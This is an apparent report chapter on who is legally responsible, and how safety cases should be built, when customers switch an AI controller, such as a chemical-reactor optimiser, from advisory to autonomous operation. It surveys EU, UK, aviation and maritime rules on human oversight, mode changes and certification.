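Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" to agent developers. A certificate would describe an agent's behavior to other developers and to other agents that might work with it. They expect certificates to help with risk assessment and with building multi-agent systems. Since a capable agent can still consult its user before every step, they want autonomy tests that are separate from capability benchmarks and that have a user work on the tasks with the agent.

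The proposal would give buyers information they now mostly get from the supplier. But a product with an autonomy setting is awkward to certify because the customer can change the user's role after the certificate is issued. The certificate would have to cover the most autonomous setting the customer can select, including anything the customer's own allow rules permit.

It should also state whether the approver is a person. Feng and colleagues count an AI system as a user if it gives an agent a task, so one agent could serve as another's approver. In OpenAI's second case, the agent that delegated the work made the same mistake as the agent that carried it out, so approval by another agent may be of little use.

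A certificate for an agent's behaviour would need renewing whenever the supplier changed the model, perhaps several times a year. A certificate for the sandbox, credentials and network rules could last longer, because those can stay the same when the model changes.

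## Who is responsible when the customer switches autonomy on?

Suppose the reactor controller, set to "act alone", overfeeds a cold vessel and the vessel bursts, injuring people. The supplier offered that setting, and the site engineer selected it. One of them should have shown beforehand that the setting was safe at this plant, and somebody now has to compensate the injured.

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to show that a product is safe. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places that duty on the provider, normally the company that develops and sells the system. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties. Under both laws, a customer who changes the product enough takes over the maker's role. Whether switching autonomy on has that effect probably depends on where the setting came from.

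| Origin of "act alone" | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, if the system is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier offers it and assesses it | Supplier stays responsible | Supplier stays responsible, and the plant must follow the instructions |
| The supplier offers it but warns against using it | Supplier stays responsible | Disputable if the supplier's assessment left the setting out |
| The plant creates it, for example with a script that accepts every proposal | Plant takes over if the supplier did not foresee the script and it makes new protection necessary | Plant probably takes over |

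### What the supplier foresaw

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the formal name of the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It treats anyone who carries out a "substantial modification" as the manufacturer of the modified machine. A change counts as substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it happens, by physical or digital means, after the machine is on the market or in service;
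- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk;
- it requires either new protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong.

If the Regulation covers the reactor, switching from "act after approval" to "act alone" meets nearly all the conditions for a substantial modification. The customer makes the change through a menu, which is a digital means. The SIF then has to act more often, so the plant needs a second shut-off valve and a second sensor, both connected to the SIF's logic. But the change must also be one the supplier did not foresee, and the supplier can hardly claim that about a setting it designed and named. The switch is therefore not a substantial modification, and the supplier remains responsible for every setting it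 shipped.

A warning in the manual doesn't change this. If anything, the sentence "do not use 'act alone' on a live process" is good evidence that the supplier foresaw that use. The supplier has a better argument if the plant is unusual. For example, if a customer connects the controller to a vessel with half the specified cooling, the supplier foresaw the setting but perhaps not this use.

If a plant writes its own script to accept every proposal, and the script is a substantial modification, the plant has to document the design, carry out a conformity assessment and declare "on its sole responsibility" that the machine complies. Article 18 imposes these duties but gives the plant no right to the supplier's technical documentation, and the plant may know very little about how the supplier trained the network. Private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

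Even an unforeseen script may not count, because it may not meet the last condition. If the plant gave its operators no credit and built the SIF for two demands a year from the start, removing approval does not require a new protective device. The cautious design also makes the plant less likely to become a manufacturer by accident.

### Misuse that anyone could predict

A machine must meet the safety requirements when customers use it as intended "or under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use outside the instructions that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Examples include the machine-tool workers who bypassed their guards with a "Golden Tongue" and a site engineer who selects a forbidden setting because it improves the yield.

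Annex III ranks information about remaining risks behind safe design and protective measures, so the supplier can't deal with "act alone" by warning against it. A supplier that considers the setting unsafe should remove or lock it.

Some workarounds are foreseeable too. Any supplier of an approval screen should expect that an operator might tape down the accept key. A supplier is less likely to predict that a contractor will work out the controller's undocumented data format to bypass the screen. But if the supplier publishes a programming interface that lets other software accept proposals, it can easily foresee a script that accepts all of them.

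The wording is flawed because misuse is judged by what a manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen, while substantial modification is defined by what the manufacturer did foresee. Under a literal reading, a careless supplier that never considered taped keys could argue that its customer has become the manufacturer. The customer could reply that the original product was unlawful because it was unsafe under foreseeable conditions. Both could be right, in which case an authority could pursue both companies.

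### When an outside body must check the learned part

Most manufacturers of machinery assess their own products, but they must involve a notified body for the categories in Part A of Annex I. Part A covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. One of the Regulation's grounds for putting a category in Part A is uncertainty in the existing methods of risk assessment for new technologies, a ground that fits learned components well.

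The manufacturer can have the notified body examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or verify a single machine. A customer who takes over the manufacturer's role for a machine in Part A has to use one of the same routes. Verifying the single machine would probably suit a plant with one reactor.

The reactor controller would not be subject to this requirement, because its purpose is to optimise yield and the SIF provides the protection. A network that recognises early signs of runaway and closes the feed would perform a safety function, though it might not count as "self-evolving". Whether the requirement applies therefore depends on what the learned component is for, and a product that only optimises can move from advice to autonomous control without any notified body assessing it.

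### The purpose in the brochure

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as ranking job applicants. Chemical production is not on that list, but an AI system can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product that needs third-party assessment. Pressure equipment is one such product group, and a reactor vessel may well belong to it. A controller sold separately is less certain to count as a component of the vessel.

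An optimiser can be a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that improves combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is efficiency, but it is a safety component if the appliance is designed such that the AI's failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. AI that only schedules the heating does not qualify, because its failure would only leave people cold or raise their bills.

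Under "advise", the reactor's supplier could argue that a wrong setpoint endangers nobody until an operator enters it, but this argument looks weak. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft guidelines, only the AI Act's own definition of a safety component counts. That definition covers components whose failure endangers people or property, and it makes no exception for systems that only advise. This is sensible, because people in experiments often accepted wrong advice.

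Much else in the Act depends on a system's intended purpose, which the provider determines through its instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. If the supplier advertises 3% more yield under "act alone" in the reactor's brochure, it will struggle to argue that the setting was not an intended use, regardless of the manual's wording.

The draft guidelines apply similar reasoning to general-purpose systems. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, cites a paragraph on providers whose materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses". DLA Piper also notes that a user who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use may take on the provider's obligations. A company that connects an office agent to its recruitment system and lets the agent reject candidates could take on those obligations.

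### Human oversight without approval

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of a high-risk system to match the system's risks and its "level of autonomy and context of use". Before selling the system, the provider must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the deployer to take. A product with three levels of autonomy therefore probably needs three sets of measures.

The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and that rule has exceptions. An "Act alone" setting can therefore be lawful if people can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it.

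The stop has to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", which is difficult for the reactor because switching the controller off leaves the last setpoints in force and the unreacted reagent in the vessel. A useful stop button would also close the feed and keep the cooling on. Recital 73 adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override. The separate function that limits unreacted reagent would be a good example.

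Oversight must also address the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A supplier that offers an "act alone" setting but tells customers not to use it must still provide oversight suitable for that setting.

### An assessment that leaves a setting out

Article 25 makes a deployer the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The definition of substantial modification differs from the one for machinery. A change qualifies only if the provider did not foresee or plan it *in the initial conformity assessment* and it either affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose.

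Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that a provider can define the scope of its first assessment broadly or narrowly, and that this choice determines who bears the burden of later reassessment. One of Schnurr's examples resembles an autonomy setting. A retailer uses the vendor's configuration screen to change how an AI system scores job applicants and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr treats this as an open case that official guidance should settle. The paper also lists changes to human oversight among those that can affect compliance.

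Suppose the reactor's supplier assesses only "advise" and "act after approval" but leaves "act alone" on the menu. If the site engineer selects "act alone", the better view seems to be that the supplier remains the provider, because it had to consider foreseeable misuse and so should have assessed that setting. On a literal reading, the engineer has made a change that the assessment did not foresee, and the plant becomes the provider. But that reading would let a supplier pass its duties to a customer by not assessing a setting it had built. No court has decided the question, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

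If the plant becomes the provider, the supplier must cooperate by sharing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This exemption suits a supplier whose customer turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one, but it is a poor fit when the system was high-risk from the start.

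Schnurr also notes that the Act does not seem to require a customer to tell the original provider about a modification, and that it is unclear how far providers must monitor what customers do. The supplier could therefore lose its legal role for a particular controller without knowing it.

A supplier can avoid this by assessing "act alone" from the beginning, so that selecting it is a planned change. Article 43 has a more specific rule for changes determined in advance, but it covers only systems that continue to learn after sale, and the reactor's network does not. The same article requires a new assessment after a substantial modification even if the current deployer keeps using the system, so the plant isn't exempt just because it isn't selling the controller.

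Schnurr suggests that authorities could periodically check whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. This would help with coding agents, whose users often expand the agent's permissions one rule at a time. Schnurr acknowledges that it would also add paperwork. The problem Schnurr describes is real, although CERRE's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in a narrow definition of substantial modification.

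### What the 2026 amendment did

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules and stopped them from applying directly to machinery. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The EU attributed the postponement to delays with standards and national authorities.

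AI in machinery will get its requirements through the Machinery Regulation instead. The European Commission must add them to Annex III by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament and the Council can block but not rewrite. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

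The delegated act does not have to reflect Articles 25 and 43, so responsibility for machinery will probably continue to depend on what the manufacturer foresaw. That test is better for a customer who selects a setting from the supplier's menu. Pressure equipment, lifts and medical devices remain directly under the AI Act. A stirred reactor combines a pressure vessel with a motor-driven stirrer, so the machinery test and the AI Act's test could apply to different parts of the same installation and lead to different conclusions about who is responsible for the same controller.

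The case for the change is that two overlapping laws would have burdened machine builders without making machines safer. The amendment calls for a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and it lets manufacturers use the AI Act's standards until the Machinery Regulation has its own. The Regulation becomes the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks.

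The European Trade Union Confederation disagrees. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake doesn't engage. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They blame sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. They point out that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one. They add that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards.

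Their last point is the strongest, because a delegated act can arrive late or require little. Their claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations is only partly right. The regulation lacks rules on data governance and bias, but it requires outside assessment of some learned safety functions and requires records of safety-related decisions. Workers also did not lose protection that was already in force, since the AI Act's rules for AI in machinery would not have applied before August 2027. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its AI requirements at the same time as other products.

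### Paying for the damage

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was negligent. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, and can ease the burden of proof where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to meet.

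Courts judge defects partly by reasonably foreseeable use, so a supplier that warned against the "act alone" setting could still be liable if the setting was defective and customers were likely to select it. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, then sells it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, the Directive uses that threshold. What the supplier foresaw can therefore also determine who is liable.

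If a defect in the controller and poor supervision by the plant both contribute to a neighbour's injury, the neighbour can claim the full amount from the supplier, which may then try to recover some of it from the plant under national law. A contract between supplier and plant can divide the cost, but it can't limit the neighbour's claim. The Directive does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the plant has to rely on its contract or insurance for the burst vessel.

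Suppliers that control their products remotely have less room to argue that a defect arose after the sale, because that defence is not available if the defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control. If a supplier changes the default from manual to automatic approval, as Anthropic did for some users of its coding agent, it can't treat the new default as the customer's modification.

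### Responsibility that moves with the mode

British law on self-driving cars handles a change of mode more directly. When the government authorises a vehicle under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, it specifies the vehicle's self-driving features and the circumstances in which each may operate. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives when a feature is on.

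Some features require a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control but isn't driving. While such a feature is engaged, that person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance and whether passengers wear seat belts. If the person needs to take over, the car must issue a "transition demand" and allow a set period for the handover. After that period, the person has a driver's responsibilities again, whether or not they have taken control.

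Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody has to monitor it or the road to be ready to intervene immediately. A company therefore can't obtain authorisation for a feature whose safety depends on a person watching all the time, as the Uber test car's did in Arizona.

For the reactor, a similar rule would make the supplier responsible for the controller's moves under "act alone", within stated limits on cooling, equipment and feed. The operator would be responsible for responding to a specific alarm within a specific time. But the reactor's supplier delivers only software, whereas a carmaker builds the whole vehicle. The plant maintains the cooling pumps and calibrates the sensors, and a supplier would reasonably refuse responsibility for a burst vessel if the plant had neglected them. The British scheme is also largely untried, since the government has planned full implementation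 for 2027.

### Selling two settings at once

A supplier has a commercial reason to assess its system at a lower autonomy setting and advertise it at a higher one. "Act after approval" is cheaper to certify because the safety case can rely on the operator, while "act alone" is easier to sell because it saves labour and may improve the yield. A customer who then switches to "act alone" is using a setting that nobody has assessed.

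EU law makes this risky in several ways. The supplier can't easily argue that a setting on its own menu was unforeseen, its brochure helps to define the intended purpose, and injured people can claim against it for foreseeable use. But some of these rules apply only after an accident, and the guidelines on intended purpose are still in draft. The British Act goes further by making it an offence for a business to market a vehicle in a way likely to mislead users about whether it can safely drive itself without monitoring. EU law has no specific equivalent for industrial controllers, so a supplier may face no consequences until an authority compares its brochure with its conformity assessment.

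## How should the safety case be built?

The reactor controller's safety case has to hold when somebody changes the autonomy setting, no matter who is responsible for the case. Engineers can design it in four main ways, which differ in who does the work for the "act alone" setting and when.

| Design | Main cost | What it proves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify for the most autonomous setting and let the customer choose freely | Full protection and evidence before the first sale, even for customers who only want advice | A plant that meets the stated requirements is safe without an approver | Lower settings have hazards of their own, and plants differ |
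| Write one argument per setting over shared modules | Three arguments to write and keep consistent | Each setting is safe under its own assumptions | A shared module hides an assumption, or nobody covers the switch itself |
| Certify the lower settings and require a fresh assessment before a switch upward | Little at the start, then delay and expert time at each plant | The lower settings are safe at the sale, and "act alone" is safe later at one plant | Someone selects "act alone" without the assessment |
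| Issue a conditional certificate that unlocks a setting | Design work at the start and checks that never stop | "Act alone" is safe while listed conditions hold | A condition lapses unnoticed, or the withdrawal itself causes danger |

### Drawing the argument

Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The top goal is the claim that the system is acceptably safe. A strategy explains how the engineers split a goal into smaller ones. Each branch ends in a solution, a piece of evidence such as a test report. Context boxes contain the conditions under which a goal applies. Engineers mark a goal they haven't yet supported as undeveloped.

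The context boxes matter most for an autonomy setting. If one of them in the reactor's tree says "an operator checks each proposal" and the site engineer selects "act alone", a reviewer can find that box, follow the lines to every goal that relies on it and reopen those goals. In a 200-page report, the same premise might appear in a dozen places or never be stated. A neat diagram can still be a mere paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues illustrate this danger with the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

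Engineers split large argument trees into modules. Each module has an interface that lists the claims other modules may use and the assumptions behind them. A team can then revise one module without rereading the rest, as long as the interface stays the same.

Habli and colleagues propose the BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded"), a safety argument for AI systems structured as a tree of modules. One module covers ethics, including whether the people affected accept the trade-offs. Another covers the whole system and its controls, such as redundancy, monitoring and human oversight. A third covers models trained for a specific purpose, and a fourth covers general-purpose models. An office agent built on a language model needs the fourth module, but the reactor controller doesn't.

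Switching off approval affects the system module first, because it removes a control. The network may then have to meet a stricter requirement, and the ethical trade-off changes because the plant gains yield while its operators and neighbours bear more risk. BIG helps an assessor find these effects, but none of its modules specifically covers a customer changing a setting.

York's method for the system module, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), comes closer. McDermid and colleagues divide it into eight phases. In one, developers write a "safe operating concept", which must cover how the system safely enters and leaves the conditions they designed it for. In another, they plan for operation outside those conditions when handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical. Under the University of York's SACE guidance, developers also analyse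 the system's decisions before they identify its hazardous scenarios. The reactor's supplier would have to repeat that analysis for "act alone", because an operator would no longer filter the decisions.

Lee and colleagues, most of them at the Australian science agency CSIRO, offer reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence. They combine these into four patterns:

- finding out through testing what a model can do;
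- comparing its risk with that of an existing system when nobody knows the right answer;
- keeping a safety case current as the model changes;
- accepting or refusing a risk against a threshold.

The pattern for changing models fits an autonomy setting best, because a new setting can make old evidence irrelevant just as a new model can. The pattern covers updates and redeployment, so a plant would have to add setting changes to the events that trigger a review. The comparison pattern is riskier here, because "no worse than operation with approval" is a weak claim if nobody has measured how many bad proposals the approver stops. The templates' case study is a system that evaluates government tenders, which is very different from a reactor.

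### Certifying for the most autonomous setting

The reasoning behind this design is that if the reactor is safe when nobody checks the proposals, a check can only help. This mostly holds for protection outside the network. A valve that closes when too much unreacted reagent has built up works the same way whoever chose the setpoint.

Evidence about the network itself, gathered for "act alone", applies less fully to the lower autonomy settings. Suppose the controller proposes a higher feed rate and a warmer jacket, so that the extra reagent reacts quickly. Under "act alone", both setpoints change together. Under "advise", the operator might enter the feed rate, be interrupted and forget the jacket. The reactor would then have a high feed and a cold vessel, which the controller never proposed and no test of the network covered. A supplier that certifies for "act alone" therefore needs a short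 argument for each lower setting, covering partly entered advice and the danger of waiting for approval.

Plants also differ, and the supplier can't inspect the cooling at every site, so its safety case has to list requirements for the plant, such as a second shut-off valve and a minimum cooling capacity. The customer is free to choose any setting only if the plant meets them, and somebody has to check that it does.

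European aviation has a rule much like this design. A March 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority the human user keeps. If several levels apply to a system, the highest one counts, "considering its full capability". The level is static, unlike an automation level that can change during a flight. An applicant in doubt should assume the higher level.

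| EASA level | What the system does | Reactor setting | What EASA expects the level to need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user gather and analyse information | None | Existing rules for display design |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | "Advise" | Explanations that let the user judge the advice |
| 2A | Acts, while the user can check every decision and intervene | "Act after approval" | Feedback on what the system decided or did, and criteria for dividing tasks |
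| 2B | Takes some decisions with relative independence and can reassign tasks with the user | None | Two-way communication and a shared picture of the situation |
| 3A | Acts, while the user overrides it when an alert calls for it | "Act alone" | A redesigned job, and enough information to override in time |
| 3B | Acts with no user involved | None | No explanations for a user, since there is none |

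Up to Level 2B, the highest level the 2024 paper covers in detail, an applicant must meet the objectives for its system's level and every level below it. EASA separately adjusts the objectives according to how critical the function is. Even a Level 1A system can be safety-critical, and for now EASA won't accept machine learning in items at the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft equipment. A system that gives advice on a critical function can therefore face stricter requirements than one that autonomously controls a trivial function.

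A weakness of the levels is that a supplier could place the reactor's "act alone" setting at Level 2A by claiming that the operator monitors every move and can always intervene. "Act after approval" is at the same level, so the switch would add no objectives. Level 3A is more accurate, because nobody should count on a person to watch a quiet screen for twelve hours. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic, and notes that just placing a human in the loop is not enough.

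None of this is yet a general rule. The 2024 paper describes itself as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and it excludes reinforcement learning, so it would not cover agents like Yokogawa's. EASA already applies its concept papers to individual certification projects through "special conditions". In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for AI trustworthiness requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025), a second proposal was expected in 2026 to bring the requirements into the rules for each part of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. The September paper still lists both texts as proposals.

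### A separate argument for each setting

If each setting has its own argument, the reactor's supplier writes some modules once and uses them in all three arguments. These could include the heat balance of the vessel, the failure data for the valves and the tests of the network. For each setting, the supplier writes separate modules on what the operator does, how often dangerous proposals reach the process and what happens after a fault.

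The saving depends on each module's interface stating the conditions under which its claims hold. Suppose the interface for the high-temperature SIF module reads "the SIF is adequate". That was true at 0.2 demands a year, the rate with approval. If an engineer cites the same claim in the argument for "act alone", the tree looks complete even though demands are now ten times as frequent. The mismatch would have been obvious if the interface had read "PFD of 0.005, adequate for up to 0.2 demands a year".

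Arguing for each setting separately can also leave out the switches between settings. Three settings have six possible switches, and a bad handover can be dangerous even if both settings are safe. Microsoft's repair agent, with its 1,024 combinations of modes, has more than a million possible switches, so the supplier would have to argue about classes of switches instead. A useful model is the "operational envelope" that Lloyd's Register, the British ship classification society, proposes for autonomous ships. It covers the system's configurations, the transitions between them and the division of tasks between people and automation, as well as the weather and the waters.

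Shipping has gone furthest in writing the mode into the certificate. Classification societies certify that ships meet their technical rules, and a class notation records a particular feature of a ship. The Norwegian society DNV launched notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships in December 2024. Vogler, Sames and colleagues at DNV describe four categories, for navigation, machinery, safety functions and operations specific to the ship's mission. Each notation has qualifiers for the mode of operation and the location of the people in control. Offshore Energy's *DNV* lists the modes as remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. A ship with decision support for navigation therefore has a different notation from one with supervised autonomy, even if the software is the same.

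Before the notations, DNV assessed such projects case by case. Vogler and colleagues say this led to inconsistent interpretations of safety and "considerable engineering overhead". They are promoting their employer's product, but the complaint is plausible and would apply to any supplier that wrote a new safety case for every customer. DNV still requires a risk assessment for each technology and adds a set of functional requirements.

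The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the code applies to individual autonomous or remote functions even when a crew is on board for other work, and approval requires a risk assessment. A human master stays responsible and must be able to intervene, but need not be on board. The ship and the remote control centre each get a certificate.

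IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) reports that the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. The IMO will first collect experience from ships in service, and expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, for entry into force in January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records that Saudi Arabia proposed including human-automation interaction, which is central to autonomy settings, but the committee left it for the experience-building phase.

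The IMO calls a ship autonomous if its technology is "designed and verified to control actions without human intervention". NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* argues that the code either removes people from the core of maritime operations, contrary to what the IMO says, or covers ships that may not be autonomous by that definition. The reactor's supplier would have the same problem if it described the "act alone" setting as needing no operator in one module but relied on the operator's vigilance in another.

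### A fresh assessment before each switch upward

Process plants already review most changes before making them. Before anyone replaces a pump with a larger one, engineers review the effect on the rest of the plant and a manager signs off on the change. The supplier of the reactor controller could certify the "advise" and "act after approval" settings, then require the same kind of review before a plant moves to "act alone".

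The customer can start early and cheaply. The later assessment also covers a real plant, with its own cooling, staff and history, rather than a hypothetical typical one. By then there is a list of rejected proposals to study and a year of the plant's measurements for testing a simulator.

The weak point is enforcement. EU law mostly doesn't treat choosing a setting the supplier foresaw as a substantial modification, so it may not require a new assessment. The supplier and the plant would have to agree on one in their contract, but a contract alone won't stop a site engineer with a password from turning on "act alone". The supplier should therefore leave that setting out of the delivered software, or lock it and release the key only after the assessment.

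The review can also become a formality, because the plant has paid for the controller, expects the extra yield and has a clean record to show the assessor. But that record comes from supervised operation, and it would take 15 years of clean autonomous operation to show that the demand rate is low enough for the old SIF to handle. An assessor who doesn't know this may accept the clean record instead of asking for better protection.

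Lowering the autonomy setting also needs some attention. After two years of "act alone", the operators have had little practice at judging proposals, and the plant may have cut a post in the control room. "Act after approval" is then no longer quite the setting that the supplier certified. EASA's concept paper includes an objective to assess whether users will lose skills and to counter this with training. The plant shouldn't delay an urgent return to "act after approval" to carry out a review, but it should check the operators' skills regularly while "act alone" is on.

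### A certificate with conditions

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering developed conditional safety certificates for machines that are first connected to each other in use. For example, a farmer may connect a tractor from one maker to a baler from another, a combination no assessor has seen, and let the baler control the tractor's speed.

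Each maker's engineers therefore write a certificate that a computer can evaluate. It lists guarantees, such as "the tractor stops within a given distance", and the demands that other equipment must meet for each guarantee to hold. An assessor checks the logic before the sale. When the farmer connects the machines, their software compares demands with guarantees and determines which functions to allow. A machine can have several guarantees of different strength, so if one demand isn't met, it may fall back to a weaker guarantee and keep working with reduced functions.

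This is the only one of these tools that was designed for conditions that change after the sale. For the reactor, the certificate could contain the rule

*"act alone" allowed = S and L and V and B and C and O*

where each letter is true or false:

- *S*: the SIF has passed its latest test, and both valves and both sensors work.
- *L*: the function that limits unreacted reagent is working.
- *V*: the model version is the one that the supplier assessed.
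- *B*: the bounds on the setpoints match the approved checksum.
- *C*: the cooling water has enough flow.
- *O*: an operator who has passed the takeover drill is on shift.

A weaker guarantee could apply while one valve is under repair, with the feed kept within a narrow range that cannot overfill the vessel with reagent. Similarly, for road vehicles, HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, recommends that the definition of an automated vehicle include a "minimum equipment list" of the subsystems that must be free of faults in each mode. A vehicle could have several such lists and combine them with different operating conditions, for instance to keep driving in a limited way after a fault or in bad weather.

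Frequent lapses are a serious drawback. If each of the six conditions holds 99% of the time and they fail independently, all six hold

*0.99<sup>6</sup> ≈ 94%*

of the time. "Act alone" would be unavailable for about 510 hours a year. If a typical lapse lasted an hour, operators would have to take over more than 500 times a year, and each handover is a chance for a mistake. The supplier can reduce this by allowing short grace periods for harmless lapses, such as a late training record, but not for a failed valve.

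A lapse can also come at a dangerous moment. If the cooling flow drops, condition *C* fails, and a simple design would switch to "act after approval" just as the vessel starts to warm. The withdrawal therefore has to bring the reactor to a safe state, as a stop button should, before an unprepared operator takes over.

A conditional certificate also does not make the hard evidence easier to produce. Someone still has to prove in advance that "act alone" is safe whenever the conditions hold. If the supplier has no good argument about the network, adding conditions about valves and training will not provide one. The software that checks the conditions is itself safety-related, because a fault in it could leave "act alone" on after the protection has failed.

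### An argument tree for "act alone"

The tree below applies these ideas to the reactor. The top goal is that the controller is acceptably safe under "act alone" on this reactor, with the assessed model version and the approved bounds. "Closed" means conventional engineering can support the goal, and "open" means the goal depends on how the learned component behaves.

1. The plant has reassessed the hazards without the approver.
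   - Engineers have identified the dangerous states of the reactor. Closed, by an ordinary hazard study.
   - They have identified every way the network could bring the reactor into those states. Open.
2. The SIF and the reagent limit are adequate for the new demand rate.
   - Together they fail dangerously no more than once in 1,000 years. Closed, by failure data, duplicate equipment and regular tests.
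   - They act in time in every dangerous state that the study identified. Closed, by calculation and tests on the plant.
   - The network causes no more than two demands a year. Open.
3. The evidence on rejected proposals supports the change.
   - The protection would have stopped every hazardous proposal that the operators rejected. Closed, by replaying them in a simulation.
   - Proposals under "act alone" will resemble the ones in the record. Open.
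4. The selector is locked and logged.
   - Only an authorised person can select "act alone", the display shows it, and a key switch disconnects the controller in the other settings. Closed, by inspection and tests.
5. The return to approval works.
   - The equipment hands over smoothly and leaves the reactor in a safe state. Closed, by tests.
   - Operators take over competently after months of watching. Partly open, because of the people and not the network.
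6. The plant withdraws "act alone" when it should.
   - The withdrawal logic responds to each listed condition. Closed, by tests.
   - The conditions would reveal that the network has become worse. Open.

Good protection makes some of the open goals unnecessary. The plant can't list every route by which a network might reach a dangerous state, but the reagent limit responds to the state, whatever the route. The first branch of the argument can therefore rest on the list of dangerous states, which comes from chemistry.

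The plant also doesn't need the demand rate if it sets its target by the PFH (probability of dangerous failure per hour) method. This suits a learned component well, because nobody has to know how often the network goes wrong. But fifty shutdowns a year would still wear out the valves and invalidate the failure data. The method also covers only equipment failures, not a hazard that the engineers overlooked and the safety instrumented function (SIF) was never built to detect.

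The third branch deals with overlooked hazards. The list of rejected proposals gains only about two hazardous entries a year, too few to establish a failure rate, but each entry can be used to test the hazard study. If the simulation shows that the protection would have missed even one of them, the study has a gap and the plant shouldn't switch. If the protection would have caught them all, the argument is somewhat stronger, but the states that operators never allowed remain untested. Those states leave the safety case's most important goal open, and only operation within narrow limits, widened in steps, can gradually reduce the doubt.

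The return to approval is still an open question because takeover drills provide too little evidence. If each of four operators does one unannounced drill every three months and all 16 drills in a year succeed, we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 17% of takeovers would fail. That isn't good enough for a protection layer, so the reactor has to stay safe for a while even if the operator does nothing.

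For the last branch, the plant needs a threshold for withdrawing "act alone". An objective in EASA's concept paper is to define target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that guarantee that the design assumptions still hold. The reactor's design assumes two demands a year. If that is right and demands arrive independently, the chance of five or more in one year is about 5%. If the network has deteriorated and the true rate is six, the chance is about 71%. Withdrawing "act alone" after the fifth demand in any year would therefore cause few false alarms and would usually catch a tripling of the demand rate within a year. The plant should also withdraw it immediately after any demand that the engineers can't explain, since such a demand may point to a hazard that nobody has studied.

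A plant with a different design can use the same goal tree. A supplier that certifies for the most autonomous setting has to support as much of the tree as possible before the first sale and turn the rest into site requirements. If each change of setting needs a fresh assessment, the plant completes the tree when it wants to switch settings. A conditional certificate turns the closed goals into continuous checks, but nobody can write an automatic check for a goal such as "the hazard study is complete".

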